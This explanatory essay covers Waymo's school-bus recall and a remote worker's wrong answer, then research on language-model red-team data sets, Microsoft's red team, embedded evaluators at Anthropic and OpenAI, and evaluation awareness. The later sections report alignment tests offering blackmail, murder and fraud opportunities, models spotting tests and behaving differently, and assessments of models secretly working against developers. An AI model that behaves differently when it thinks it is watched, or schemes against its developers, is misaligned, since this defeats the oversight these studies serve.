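Waymo explained the failures in December 2025 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, the form manufacturers use to report defects to the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's software has features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and Waymo deployed it widely in mid-September. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking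 the bus or another priority vehicle. It then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

Waymo said the features for clearing the way predated the release and hadn't previously caused this behaviour. Clearing the way makes sense when a city bus is trying to pull out, but a school bus with its stop arm out has stopped so that children can cross.

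The first event that Waymo attributes to the fault happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then continued past the extended stop arm. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software prioritizes staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way. The recall covered 3,067 cars, and Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. None of the events involved a collision.

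Programmers call this kind of failure a regression, meaning that an update breaks something that used to work. A new prediction method can be more accurate overall and still cause a failure in one situation, because another part of the program acts on its predictions. Testing the predictions alone may not reveal the problem, and test results from before the update won't reveal it either, even if they cover the features that use the predictions.

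Testers usually guard against regressions by rerunning old tests on every new release. This works only if one of the tests includes the situation that triggers the failure and runs long enough for the failure to happen. If a test ends once the car has stopped for the bus, a car that would have driven off ten seconds later will pass. The tester has to keep the bus stopped with its lights flashing until the car has either moved or waited for the whole stop. Waymo hasn't published its school-bus tests, so outsiders can't tell whether it had one like this.

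Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, thinks such regressions also weaken the evidence from past driving. He points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that a new failure means the earlier miles were driven by different software. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, before the release, and were adding about 2 million a week by October. At that rate, they drove only about 18 million miles between mid-September and 17 November. Successive releases presumably have a lot in common, so the older miles still have some value, but they are weak evidence about any behaviour that an update changes.

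### How the failures came to light

Waymo reported that it had found the event of 22 September through its own monitoring. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children getting off, and continued down the other side. WXIA-TV, a local station, broadcast video of it, according to MPR News (2025). The broadcast led the regulator to open an inquiry on 17 October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). It is unclear whether this was the event Waymo had found, because Waymo described a car that slowed and the regulator described one that stopped.

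The Atlanta video depended on someone filming at the right moment, whereas Austin had cameras on every bus. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the district released video of 19 violations between the first day of school and 14 November, or about one and a half a week. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one case a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

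The district's lawyers set out the total in a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). They also complained that five of the violations had happened after Waymo told the district, on 5 November, that new software was in place. By mid-January the total was 24, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Together the counts give this sequence:

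| Period | Violations in Austin | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 5 November 2025 | 14 | Not yet installed |
| 5 to 14 November | 5 | Reaching cars in stages |
| Mid-November to mid-January 2026 | 5 | Installed on every car |

The five violations in early November are weaker evidence against the fix than the district thought, because some or all of those cars may still have been running the old software. But they do show that Waymo told the district too early that the problem was solved. The first clear case after the fix came on 1 December. The district said in a statement, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*, that the bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute before the car passed it.

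There were five violations in two months, but about three of those weeks were school holidays. At the old rate of one and a half a week, the remaining five weeks would have produced seven or eight violations. Even at that rate, five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so by January it was impossible to tell from the district's figures whether the fix had helped.

The counts also cover only places where someone was recording. Koopman notes that most of the reports come from Austin because its buses have enforcement cameras. He puts Waymo's Austin fleet at 200 cars, about one in 15 of the recalled cars. If the others had behaved the same way and met stopped buses as often, the 19 violations in Austin would mean nearly 300 nationwide. The true number could be far from that because cities differ in their traffic laws and number of school buses, but the cameras probably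 recorded only a minority of the failures.

### Failures that the recall doesn't explain

The recall report describes cars that stop or slow down for a bus and then move too soon. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman objects that in many of the videos the car never visibly slowed. Kris Hafezizadeh, the Austin district's transport director, told School Transportation News that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all.

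Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, which leaves at least seven of the district's 19 violations unexplained. Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, according to Education Week (2026). The new release can't have caused any that happened before 20 August.

The cars therefore probably failed in more than one way. A car that stops and then leaves has detected the need to stop but then prioritised something else. A car that never slows may have failed to detect the signals, or may have detected them and not applied the rule. Each failure needs a different repair, so fixing the first would leave the others in place. Waymo said that its November software included other improvements around school buses, but the recall report does not describe them.

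### Whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the problem was solved, but Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed the updated software did better than human drivers in these situations. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, repeated the claim in January in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

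Human drivers in the Austin school district used to commit 10,000 to 12,000 school-bus violations a year and now commit a little over 7,000. Koopman estimates that Waymo's cars have a much higher rate. He compares 24 violations by 200 cars, or 12 per 100 cars, with a rate of about 1% for local drivers. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo because a robotaxi is on the road for much more of the day. In October 2025, the regulator estimated that Waymo had 2,000 cars driving about 2 million miles a week in total. That is 1,000 miles a week per car, perhaps four times what a private car covers, which would reduce the gap from twelvefold to about threefold.

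A fair comparison would use how often drivers who meet a stopped school bus pass it illegally. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus. With that number and a full list of incidents, NHTSA could calculate the failure rate in use. The recall report mentions that Waymo's safety board looked at rates for human drivers, but it doesn't give them, so outsiders can't check Waymo's claim or Koopman's.

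The comparison also depends on which human driver a robotaxi is measured against. NIEON, the always attentive simulated driver in Waymo's collision tests, would hardly ever miss a bus with flashing red lights on a clear morning, so matching it is a much higher standard than doing better than the drivers cited in Austin. Koopman's standard is that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent driver in each specific situation. Waymo pointed to its overall record, which by its count includes 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. Even if accurate, that figure doesn't rule out a weakness around school buses.

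The district's assistant police chief said that about 98% of the drivers cited in the first semester did not receive a second citation. Citing one Waymo car does not change how the others drive. A software fix reaches the whole fleet, so a good one can do more than thousands of citations, but every car keeps the fault if the fix does not work.

### Four hours in a car park

In early December 2025, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of his buses and a car park. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they worked for four hours. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he told School Transportation News.

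Hafezizadeh described the session as a test of the software, but Waymo, in a statement that Koopman quotes, called its work with the district a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Recordings of flashing lights are useful for training a model to recognise them, but a test of the driving software has to let the car decide what to do. The session may still have been useful despite the violations that followed, since Waymo would have needed time to turn recordings into better software.

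Sampling seven kinds of bus makes sense if the problem is recognition, because lamps may differ in position, brightness and rhythm, and a car that has learned from one kind of bus may misread another. But in the failure that Waymo described in its recall report, the car had already begun to yield to the bus. A car can identify every lamp correctly and still drive on because it calculates that it is in the way. To test that decision, engineers need a car that is driving itself, a bus that stops for as long as it would on a real route, and traffic that might trigger the wrong response. Waymo could stage all of this at Castle, where it runs its structured tests.

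This is an inference from the public accounts. Waymo's internal tests are not public, and the company may have tested those decisions on a track or in simulation while it collected the recordings in Austin.

### The remote worker who answered "No"

Waymo's cars can send a request for help to a person over a data link when the software can't confidently interpret a scene. This process went wrong on 12 January 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends safety measures but doesn't regulate, reconstructed the events from video in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

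At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers.

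The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) overstates the investigators' findings. The investigators reported that the worker gave a wrong answer, but they have not determined the probable cause. Their preliminary report doesn't cover what the worker could see on the screen, how long they had to answer or what training they had received. These details matter because a worker who carelessly misread a clear picture would call for a different remedy from one who saw a blurred picture in which the lights happened to be off.

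The software initially responded well by stopping the car, detecting that it was uncertain about the signals and requesting help from a worker. This arrangement depends on the worker answering correctly, and here the answer replaced a safe response with an unlawful one. Better recognition of the lights might also have helped, because the software would have had less need to request help. The recordings from the car park were therefore relevant to this failure, even if they would not have tested the worker.

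Some simple arithmetic shows why testers should include the remote staff. Suppose that the car refers a share $r$ of its encounters with stopped school buses to a worker. It wrongly passes the bus in a share $f$ of the encounters that it handles alone, and the worker wrongly tells it to go in a share $e$ of the others. If the car always obeys, then

$$\text{share of buses wrongly passed} = (1-r)\,f + r\,e.$$

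Suppose, with invented figures, that $r$ is 5%, $f$ is 0.1% and $e$ is 2%. The software then contributes 0.095 percentage points to the failure rate and the workers contribute 0.1. The workers cause slightly more than half of the failures, although the car consults them in only one of every 20 encounters. A test of the car alone would miss all the failures the workers cause.

Testing the workers separately is useful but can mislead. They see the scenes that confused the software, so engineers can learn little about $e$ from a high score on ordinary pictures of buses. A better test would replay real requests whose answers are known, with the same video quality and time pressure as in service. Engineers could also stage a stopped bus on a track and let the car contact a worker who doesn't know it's a test. This would show them whether the car should ever accept a "No" when its own cameras show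 a stop arm. The builder could, for example, require a second worker to agree, or let the car resume only after the arm has folded back.

Before the January event, in its request of 3 December, NHTSA had similarly defined the system under investigation to include anything on or off the vehicle that contributes to the driving. It asked what role remote workers play at stopped school buses and under what criteria they or the software may let a car proceed. It also requested video of any help the workers gave in the reported incidents. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey began his own inquiry into remote workers, writing to Waymo and six other companies. In its report, his office complains that the public had known little about how much driverless cars depend on these workers.

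### The regulator's second inquiry

The violations continued into the spring. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes one in Austin on 25 March. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a recall solved the problem. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 cars, nearly three quarters of Waymo's cars. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix.

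The number of incidents could rise after the fix even if each encounter with a bus had become safer. The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before Waymo replaced it, while the period after the fix had lasted almost a year when the query began. Waymo's cars were also driving more. But a complete fix would have left hardly any incidents, and the regulator now wants to know what caused the later ones.

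The public cannot work out the rate either. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the regulator has marked as confidential both its total and the number of incidents Waymo reported. Austin's published counts show the opposite pattern, with 19 violations before mid-November and five in the following two months. The regulator must have counted incidents from later months, from other cities or from Waymo's own records.

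Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. If that is right, it is better evidence than the January figures. At about one violation a week, the rate in Austin that winter, several months of term without a citation would be very unlikely by chance. Either the software improved after March or the cars now meet fewer buses. But citations mostly come from places with cameras on their buses, and when a car passes a bus elsewhere, usually only Waymo has a record of it. Waymo's reply and the regulator's finding could both be correct, since many of the later incidents may have happened between November and March. In that case, a later change may have solved the problem, and the software Waymo named as the remedy in its recall may not have been enough. If the regulator concludes that the remedy was inadequate, it can ask for a new or wider recall.

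## How language-model red teams build their test sets

Testing a language model is harder than testing whether a car obeys the law beside a school bus with its stop arm out, because a user can type anything and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people who make or use red-team data sets, which are collections of prompts or conversations meant to draw harmful answers out of a model.

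The researchers looked for participants on Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two public sites where developers shared data and code. They found 107 suitable people, ranked them by how often others had downloaded, bookmarked or cited their work, and invited 76, starting with the highest-ranked. Of the 22 who accepted, 12 had written or collected their own data and 10 had reused existing sets. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and the two researchers who conducted them sorted the answers into themes.

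Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and all had a background in computer science. Only three of the 16 people invited from industry agreed to take part, so the study mostly describes academic work. That work still matters outside universities because the ranking favoured people whose prompts many others download and reuse.

### Searching for prompts that succeed

Twenty participants thought of red teaming as a search. One called it a "very hard exploration problem", since a prompt can be any combination of text and nobody can try them all. These participants judged a method mainly by its attack success rate and by how much of the range of possible prompts it covered. The other two thought of red teaming as detection. They wanted to recognise replies that contradict earlier ones or contain hate speech, and they scored their results against labels fixed in advance.

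Several of the searchers worried about variety, because a hit rate can count one failure many times. If 40 of 100 prompts reword a single request, and the model mishandles only that request, the hit rate is 40%. But there is only one failure mode, and a single repair would bring the rate to zero. One participant found such repetition in BeaverTails, a popular set that sorts harmful questions into 14 categories. It lists more than 100 harmful actions, but he said most of the sentences were rewordings of the same ones.

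### Where the prompts come from

People who reuse a data set also adopt its definition of harm. Some participants reused one because little else was available, and others because they wanted a fair comparison with an earlier paper that had used it. Reuse is a sensible way to compare two attack methods, since both are tested on the same prompts, but it doesn't show that the prompts resemble what users of any particular product would send.

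Participants rarely questioned the categories they inherited, although one threw out 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because the labels didn't match his understanding of copyright. Choosing a sample also means ranking harms. For example, another participant took mostly prompts about illegal acts and few about fake celebrity news, which he thought less serious.

Teams make similar choices when they write new prompts. One team that studied stigma asked people for examples and read earlier papers, then kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States.

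Four participants instead gathered conversations between people and models. One of them chose 22 categories of risk before holding test sessions in Spanish and Basque. Another collected posts from an online forum where users discussed how to "tame" a social chatbot, then sorted what the users had done into six types of risk. Choosing the categories first makes it easy to check that testers have tried each one, but testers may miss a harm that nobody listed. Sorting afterwards can catch such a harm, though the result depends more on the sorter's judgement.

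The forum posts are good evidence of how people provoke a chatbot outside a laboratory, but not of ordinary use, because many of those users were trying to make it misbehave.

### Deciding whether an answer is harmful

After a model answers, someone has to decide whether it failed. A reply can begin with a refusal and then give harmful advice. The same prompt may succeed once and fail the next time. Two participants couldn't decide whether a model violates copyright by supplying the lyrics of an Ed Sheeran song. A researcher working abroad was unsure about prompts on smoking cannabis because the law was different in their home country.

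Participants also disagreed about whether a useless answer counts as a hit. If someone asks how to build a bomb and the model makes up instructions that could never work, it has engaged with a forbidden request but hasn't given any real help. If a model engages with 50 of 100 requests but gives accurate instructions in only 10 cases, its testers can report a hit rate of 50% or 10%, depending on whether they count useless answers.

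Testers often turn to automatic judging when their collections are large. One participant had run a contest that produced more than 2 million conversations, far too many for people to read. Most automatic judges are language models, and participants complained that a judge may give the same item different scores on different occasions. Judges can also be wrong in a consistent direction, like the classifiers Moshood and colleagues used, which reported far too many failures.

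Eight participants had people check at least some of the results, but most had no particular criteria for choosing those people. One participant said that only a professional can tell whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Yet none of the 22 participants had worked with an expert from outside computer science on a red-teaming project.

### What the imagined attacker leaves out

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' main criticism is that testers tend to picture a malicious user. Red teaming came to AI from computer security, where a threat usually means somebody hostile. Testers who have such a person in mind write forbidden requests and, according to the researchers, overlook the setting in which people use a model, the way a conversation develops, and who the user is.

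The same answer can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. For example, a table of maximum drug doses is useful in a reference tool for nurses but alarming in a homework helper for children. Most participants tested models without any product in mind.

Nineteen of the 22 tested one prompt and one reply at a time, although real users often keep talking. In one cited study, certain models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange. Some harms also can't be traced to a single bad reply. A companion chatbot may keep flirting with someone who has asked it to stop, even though each message might look acceptable by itself.

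Participants rarely asked whom a reply might hurt. They assessed risk for people in general, which hides the risk for teenagers or older adults.

One participant asked a model, in English and in Chinese, whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect his eyesight. The English reply warned that it would inevitably ruin his vision, and added sarcastically that going blind now would spare him trouble later. The Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged him to keep using the phone freely. An anxious parent might ask the same question without trying to attack the model. A search for prompts that make a model break a rule would probably miss it, because asking about eyesight breaks no rule.

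Alvarado Garcia and colleagues recommend that testers narrow the search by first choosing a group of users, a setting and a kind of conversation. Testers would then ask people who know that setting which harms to expect, before assessing whole conversations as they unfold.

The interviews support the claim that these testers left out context, but the researchers didn't compare data sets, so they can't show that testers who consider context find more failures or worse ones. The researchers specialise in human-computer interaction, and their remedy is more of their own field's methods. For some harms, such as help with weapons, a hostile stranger is the right person to imagine. Someone testing a general-purpose model before anyone has built a product on it also has no single setting to choose. The advice is most convincing for a finished product with a known purpose.

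### Builders who leave security to someone else

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, found nearly the opposite habit among people who build models. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. To avoid attracting people with a special interest in the subject, they didn't mention security or privacy when recruiting.

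Nearly half of the participants in Mink and colleagues' study had never heard of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks that use malicious inputs or training data. Only one had put any defence against such attacks in place. Only one reported testing a model for them before release, and none monitored for them afterwards. One participant considered computer science and cybersecurity "completely separate fields", and another had never worked on a project with his company's security team. Asked who was responsible for protecting a model, participants named the security staff, the web developers or the owner of the company.

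This division of labour left gaps. One participant's firm let clients send inputs to its models over the internet, which is enough access for an attacker to fool them, but he thought an attacker would first have to break into the firm's computers. The exception was a defence contractor who met attackers often and had to persuade his suppliers that the threat was real.

These builders looked for failures, but only informally. One invited his colleagues to try any input on his model and promised "a treat if you can break the model", a small-scale version of Beat the Machine. Others tried negative numbers, very large numbers, unfamiliar formats and complicated sentences, or gave the model to clients and waited for complaints.

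Mink and colleagues regard testing with strange formats and negative numbers as weak because it is unlikely to expose sophisticated attacks. It deserves more credit as a search for realistic failures, since real customers do send such inputs. The builders who ran these tests considered only clumsy users, whereas most of the red-team researchers focused on attackers and overlooked ordinary users.

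The two studies aren't strictly comparable. Mink and colleagues' participants mostly forecast sales or classified images and documents, they spoke several years earlier, and neither group of researchers claims to have a representative sample. But a tester's training seems likely to influence who they imagine using the system, and therefore which failures they find.

### Microsoft starts from the product

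Some companies have tried to cover both kinds of user. Microsoft formed an AI red team in 2018, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

The team starts with the harms a product could do and works backwards to how they might happen. To work out which harms are plausible, its members ask what the system can do and where people will use it. A capable model creates some risks that a small one doesn't, because the small one can't follow the instructions involved. The use matters at least as much, because a detail made up by the same model is far more dangerous in a summary of a patient's medical records than in a story.

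For each test, the team writes down the system, the person it is imitating, the methods that person uses, the weakness that allows the failure, and the resulting harm. The person may be a scammer or an ordinary user who runs into trouble by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that producing harmful content for someone who never wanted it is worse than producing it for someone who worked hard to get it. They criticize most safety research for assuming that users have bad intent. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues published much the same criticism a year later.

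In one case study, the team examined how a chatbot's responses might harm the mental health of a user in distress. The testers played someone who has depressive thoughts or talks of self-harm, over several turns of conversation. They had to consider the setting, the course of the conversation and the user's vulnerability, which most of the interviewed researchers left out.

The case also shows why such tests are hard to judge. A chatbot that refuses to discuss self-harm may satisfy a simple rule against dangerous content and still leave a desperate person feeling rejected. The person judging the response needs to know what a good one would be to spot the failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise think human experts have to judge answers in specialised subjects such as medicine.

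Another case study with an ordinary user examined bias in an image generator. The testers described people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning their sex, generated many pictures from each description, and counted how the program portrayed them. One picture of a female secretary is not a failure, but ten in a row would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 tries if the program were equally likely to draw a man or a woman. A tester who collects single bad pictures, as participants in Adversarial Nibbler did, could easily miss a failure that appears only in the totals.

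### Why the team tries simple attacks first

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers not to begin with attacks that calculate the most damaging small change to an input. The calculation usually requires the model's internal numbers, which outsiders can't see in most commercial products. Real attackers generally find it easier to write a clever prompt or exploit another part of the product. In one of the team's case studies, the weak point was an outdated video-processing component, a conventional software flaw that a test of the model alone would have missed.

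The advice agrees with Gilmer and colleagues' argument about altered images, but it comes from experience rather than a controlled comparison. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't count how many failures each method found for a given amount of work, and a team that tries simple attacks first will naturally find most of its failures with them.

The advice may also depend on how well the product is defended. Anthropic's two-stage classifiers, for instance, held out against bounty hunters but not against experts with automated tools. Trying simple attacks first is still sensible, because any product that they break needs repair. Against a well-defended product, however, simple attacks may find no failures, and the tester may learn little from them.

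### Why a red team's finds are not a benchmark

Bullwinkel and colleagues also distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. A benchmark is easy to run on many models, but it covers only harms that its writers had already defined. Red teaming takes much more human work and produces no comparable score, but it can reveal a new kind of harm, or one that arises only in a particular product.

At Microsoft, the red team identifies possible harms, and others then measure how serious they are. A failure the team finds can become the basis of a new benchmark, but how many failures it finds depends on its skill and how long it looks.

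By this standard, several of the researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed were benchmarking. Someone who runs the 500 prompts of AdvBench, another widely reused set, against a new model and reports a percentage is measuring known harms with a fixed test, even if they call it red teaming. Much of the criticism of inherited definitions and repetitive prompts applies to this kind of testing, and would be less troubling if researchers described their results as benchmark scores. The percentage also doesn't measure how often the model fails in use. To estimate that, testers would need something like a sample of real conversations.

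### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Microsoft's red team tests its own employer's products. OpenAI says that outsiders protect a company against "self-confirmation", which is the usual reason for involving them. But outsiders normally see only what any customer sees, and they depend on the company's goodwill. One participant in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study said that OpenAI had cut off his laboratory's access for breaking the terms of use. The laboratory had been testing for harmful content, which is hard to do without generating some.

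Even invited reviewers used to work under tight restrictions. Before OpenAI released its freely downloadable model gpt-oss-120b in 2025, it tested whether a malicious person could retrain the model for dangerous purposes. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods and made 17 recommendations. But OpenAI kept the review's scope narrow, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to submit its October article about the review to OpenAI for approval.

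A year later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes. The company supplies the team's equipment and workspace and may require it to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

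OpenAI followed in November 2026. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research and Transluce published their own accounts of the terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further conditions.

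| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models, selected internal tests, and records of earlier training and tests |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | One public report, with no results on models that only OpenAI uses |
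| Redaction | Anthropic may remove non-public information | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove intellectual property and other non-public information |

At OpenAI, Apollo Research will examine whether models might secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. This search will include failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the training run, but METR decides what to look for in it.

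Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than outside assessment.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outsiders employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether they may see more than the agreement provides. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It accepts no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

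Talking to staff is one of the main advantages of working inside a company, but the rules bar Apollo Research from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

### Independence against inside knowledge

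Myers and colleagues worried about testers who are too close to a program, while Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) raises the concern that testers can be too far from a system to test it properly. Outside testers have often tested a model shortly before release, when it is finished. By then the company's staff may have used it for a long time, and some of the worst failures could happen during that use. Much of the risk also depends on things testers can't learn by prompting the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all of its systems.

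Apollo Research's remaining argument is that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. If so, good behaviour on an artificial prompt is weak evidence of how the model behaves in real use, however cleverly a tester wrote the prompt. An assessor inside the company can instead read records of what the model did while employees used it for ordinary work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, also favours working from the inside. It recommends continuous assessment and detailed public reports at least every three months.

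Working inside a company makes it harder to stay independent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially, but this doesn't cover friendships.

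Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. This is a serious weakness if evaluators are meant to stop a company from doing something dangerous, but it matters less if they are meant to find failures and tell the public, which mainly requires access and the freedom to publish.

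The first results suggest that evaluators have only partial freedom to publish. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR writes that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it lists the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check METR's reasoning. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence is open to several interpretations.

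That assessment measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, so commercial secrets were central to it. An assessor who finds that a chatbot gives bad advice to teenagers should be able to publish more of the evidence. Other kinds of failure have to stay secret for a while because publishing them would help attackers. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly accept such delays, but readers of a delayed report need to know which version failed and whether anyone has tested the fix.

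A company can more easily have testers who are both independent and well informed if it divides up the work of testing. Builders can tell outsiders who uses the product, what earlier tests found and which parts changed recently. The outsiders can then choose the tests, judge the answers and write the report. Mink and colleagues' interviews show that separating the two groups does not ensure that they share what they know. The security teams were independent of the builders, but many builders never learned what those teams knew.

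Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. These assessors negotiate their terms with each company, whereas accredited biometric laboratories follow a common test procedure. Transluce will at least describe its working conditions according to a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, so that readers can compare them with those of other assessors.

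The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may be the most important restriction. Apollo Research argues for working inside companies largely because of what models do before release. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses. Transluce's full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its public report will cover only models that OpenAI has already released.

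## Testing chatbots on conversations taken from real use

Apollo Research wants assessors inside AI companies partly because a language model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. A web-page classifier can't do this, since it gives a page the same score whether a paid tester or an advertiser submits it. A recent language model processes the whole conversation, including any signs that somebody staged it. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness", which doesn't imply consciousness, when a model can distinguish tests from real use or when its written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test.

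Evaluation awareness can make a model behave better, because its reasoning treats the conversation as a test, or worse, because it treats the consequences as unreal. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write that this awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic held back the full results of one such set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. The tests were variants of three scenarios that gave the model chances to commit blackmail, attempt a murder and frame someone for financial crimes. The model's reasoning often identified all three scenarios as tests.

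### How well models can spot a test

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 1,000 transcripts of both kinds from 61 sources and asked nine leading models which were tests. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which an AI agent used software tools to carry out a task.

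*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which reports those figures, updated the method. Needham and colleagues had chosen five questions that worked well on one model, GPT-4.1, and put them to all nine models. But a question that brings out the ability in one model can leave another scoring close to chance, so Li and colleagues chose up to five questions separately for each model. They tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, and scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the models tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest scored highest. The two studies used different transcripts, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure how much models have improved.

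These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper limit, because a model that fails when asked is unlikely to notice a test unprompted. This reasoning assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

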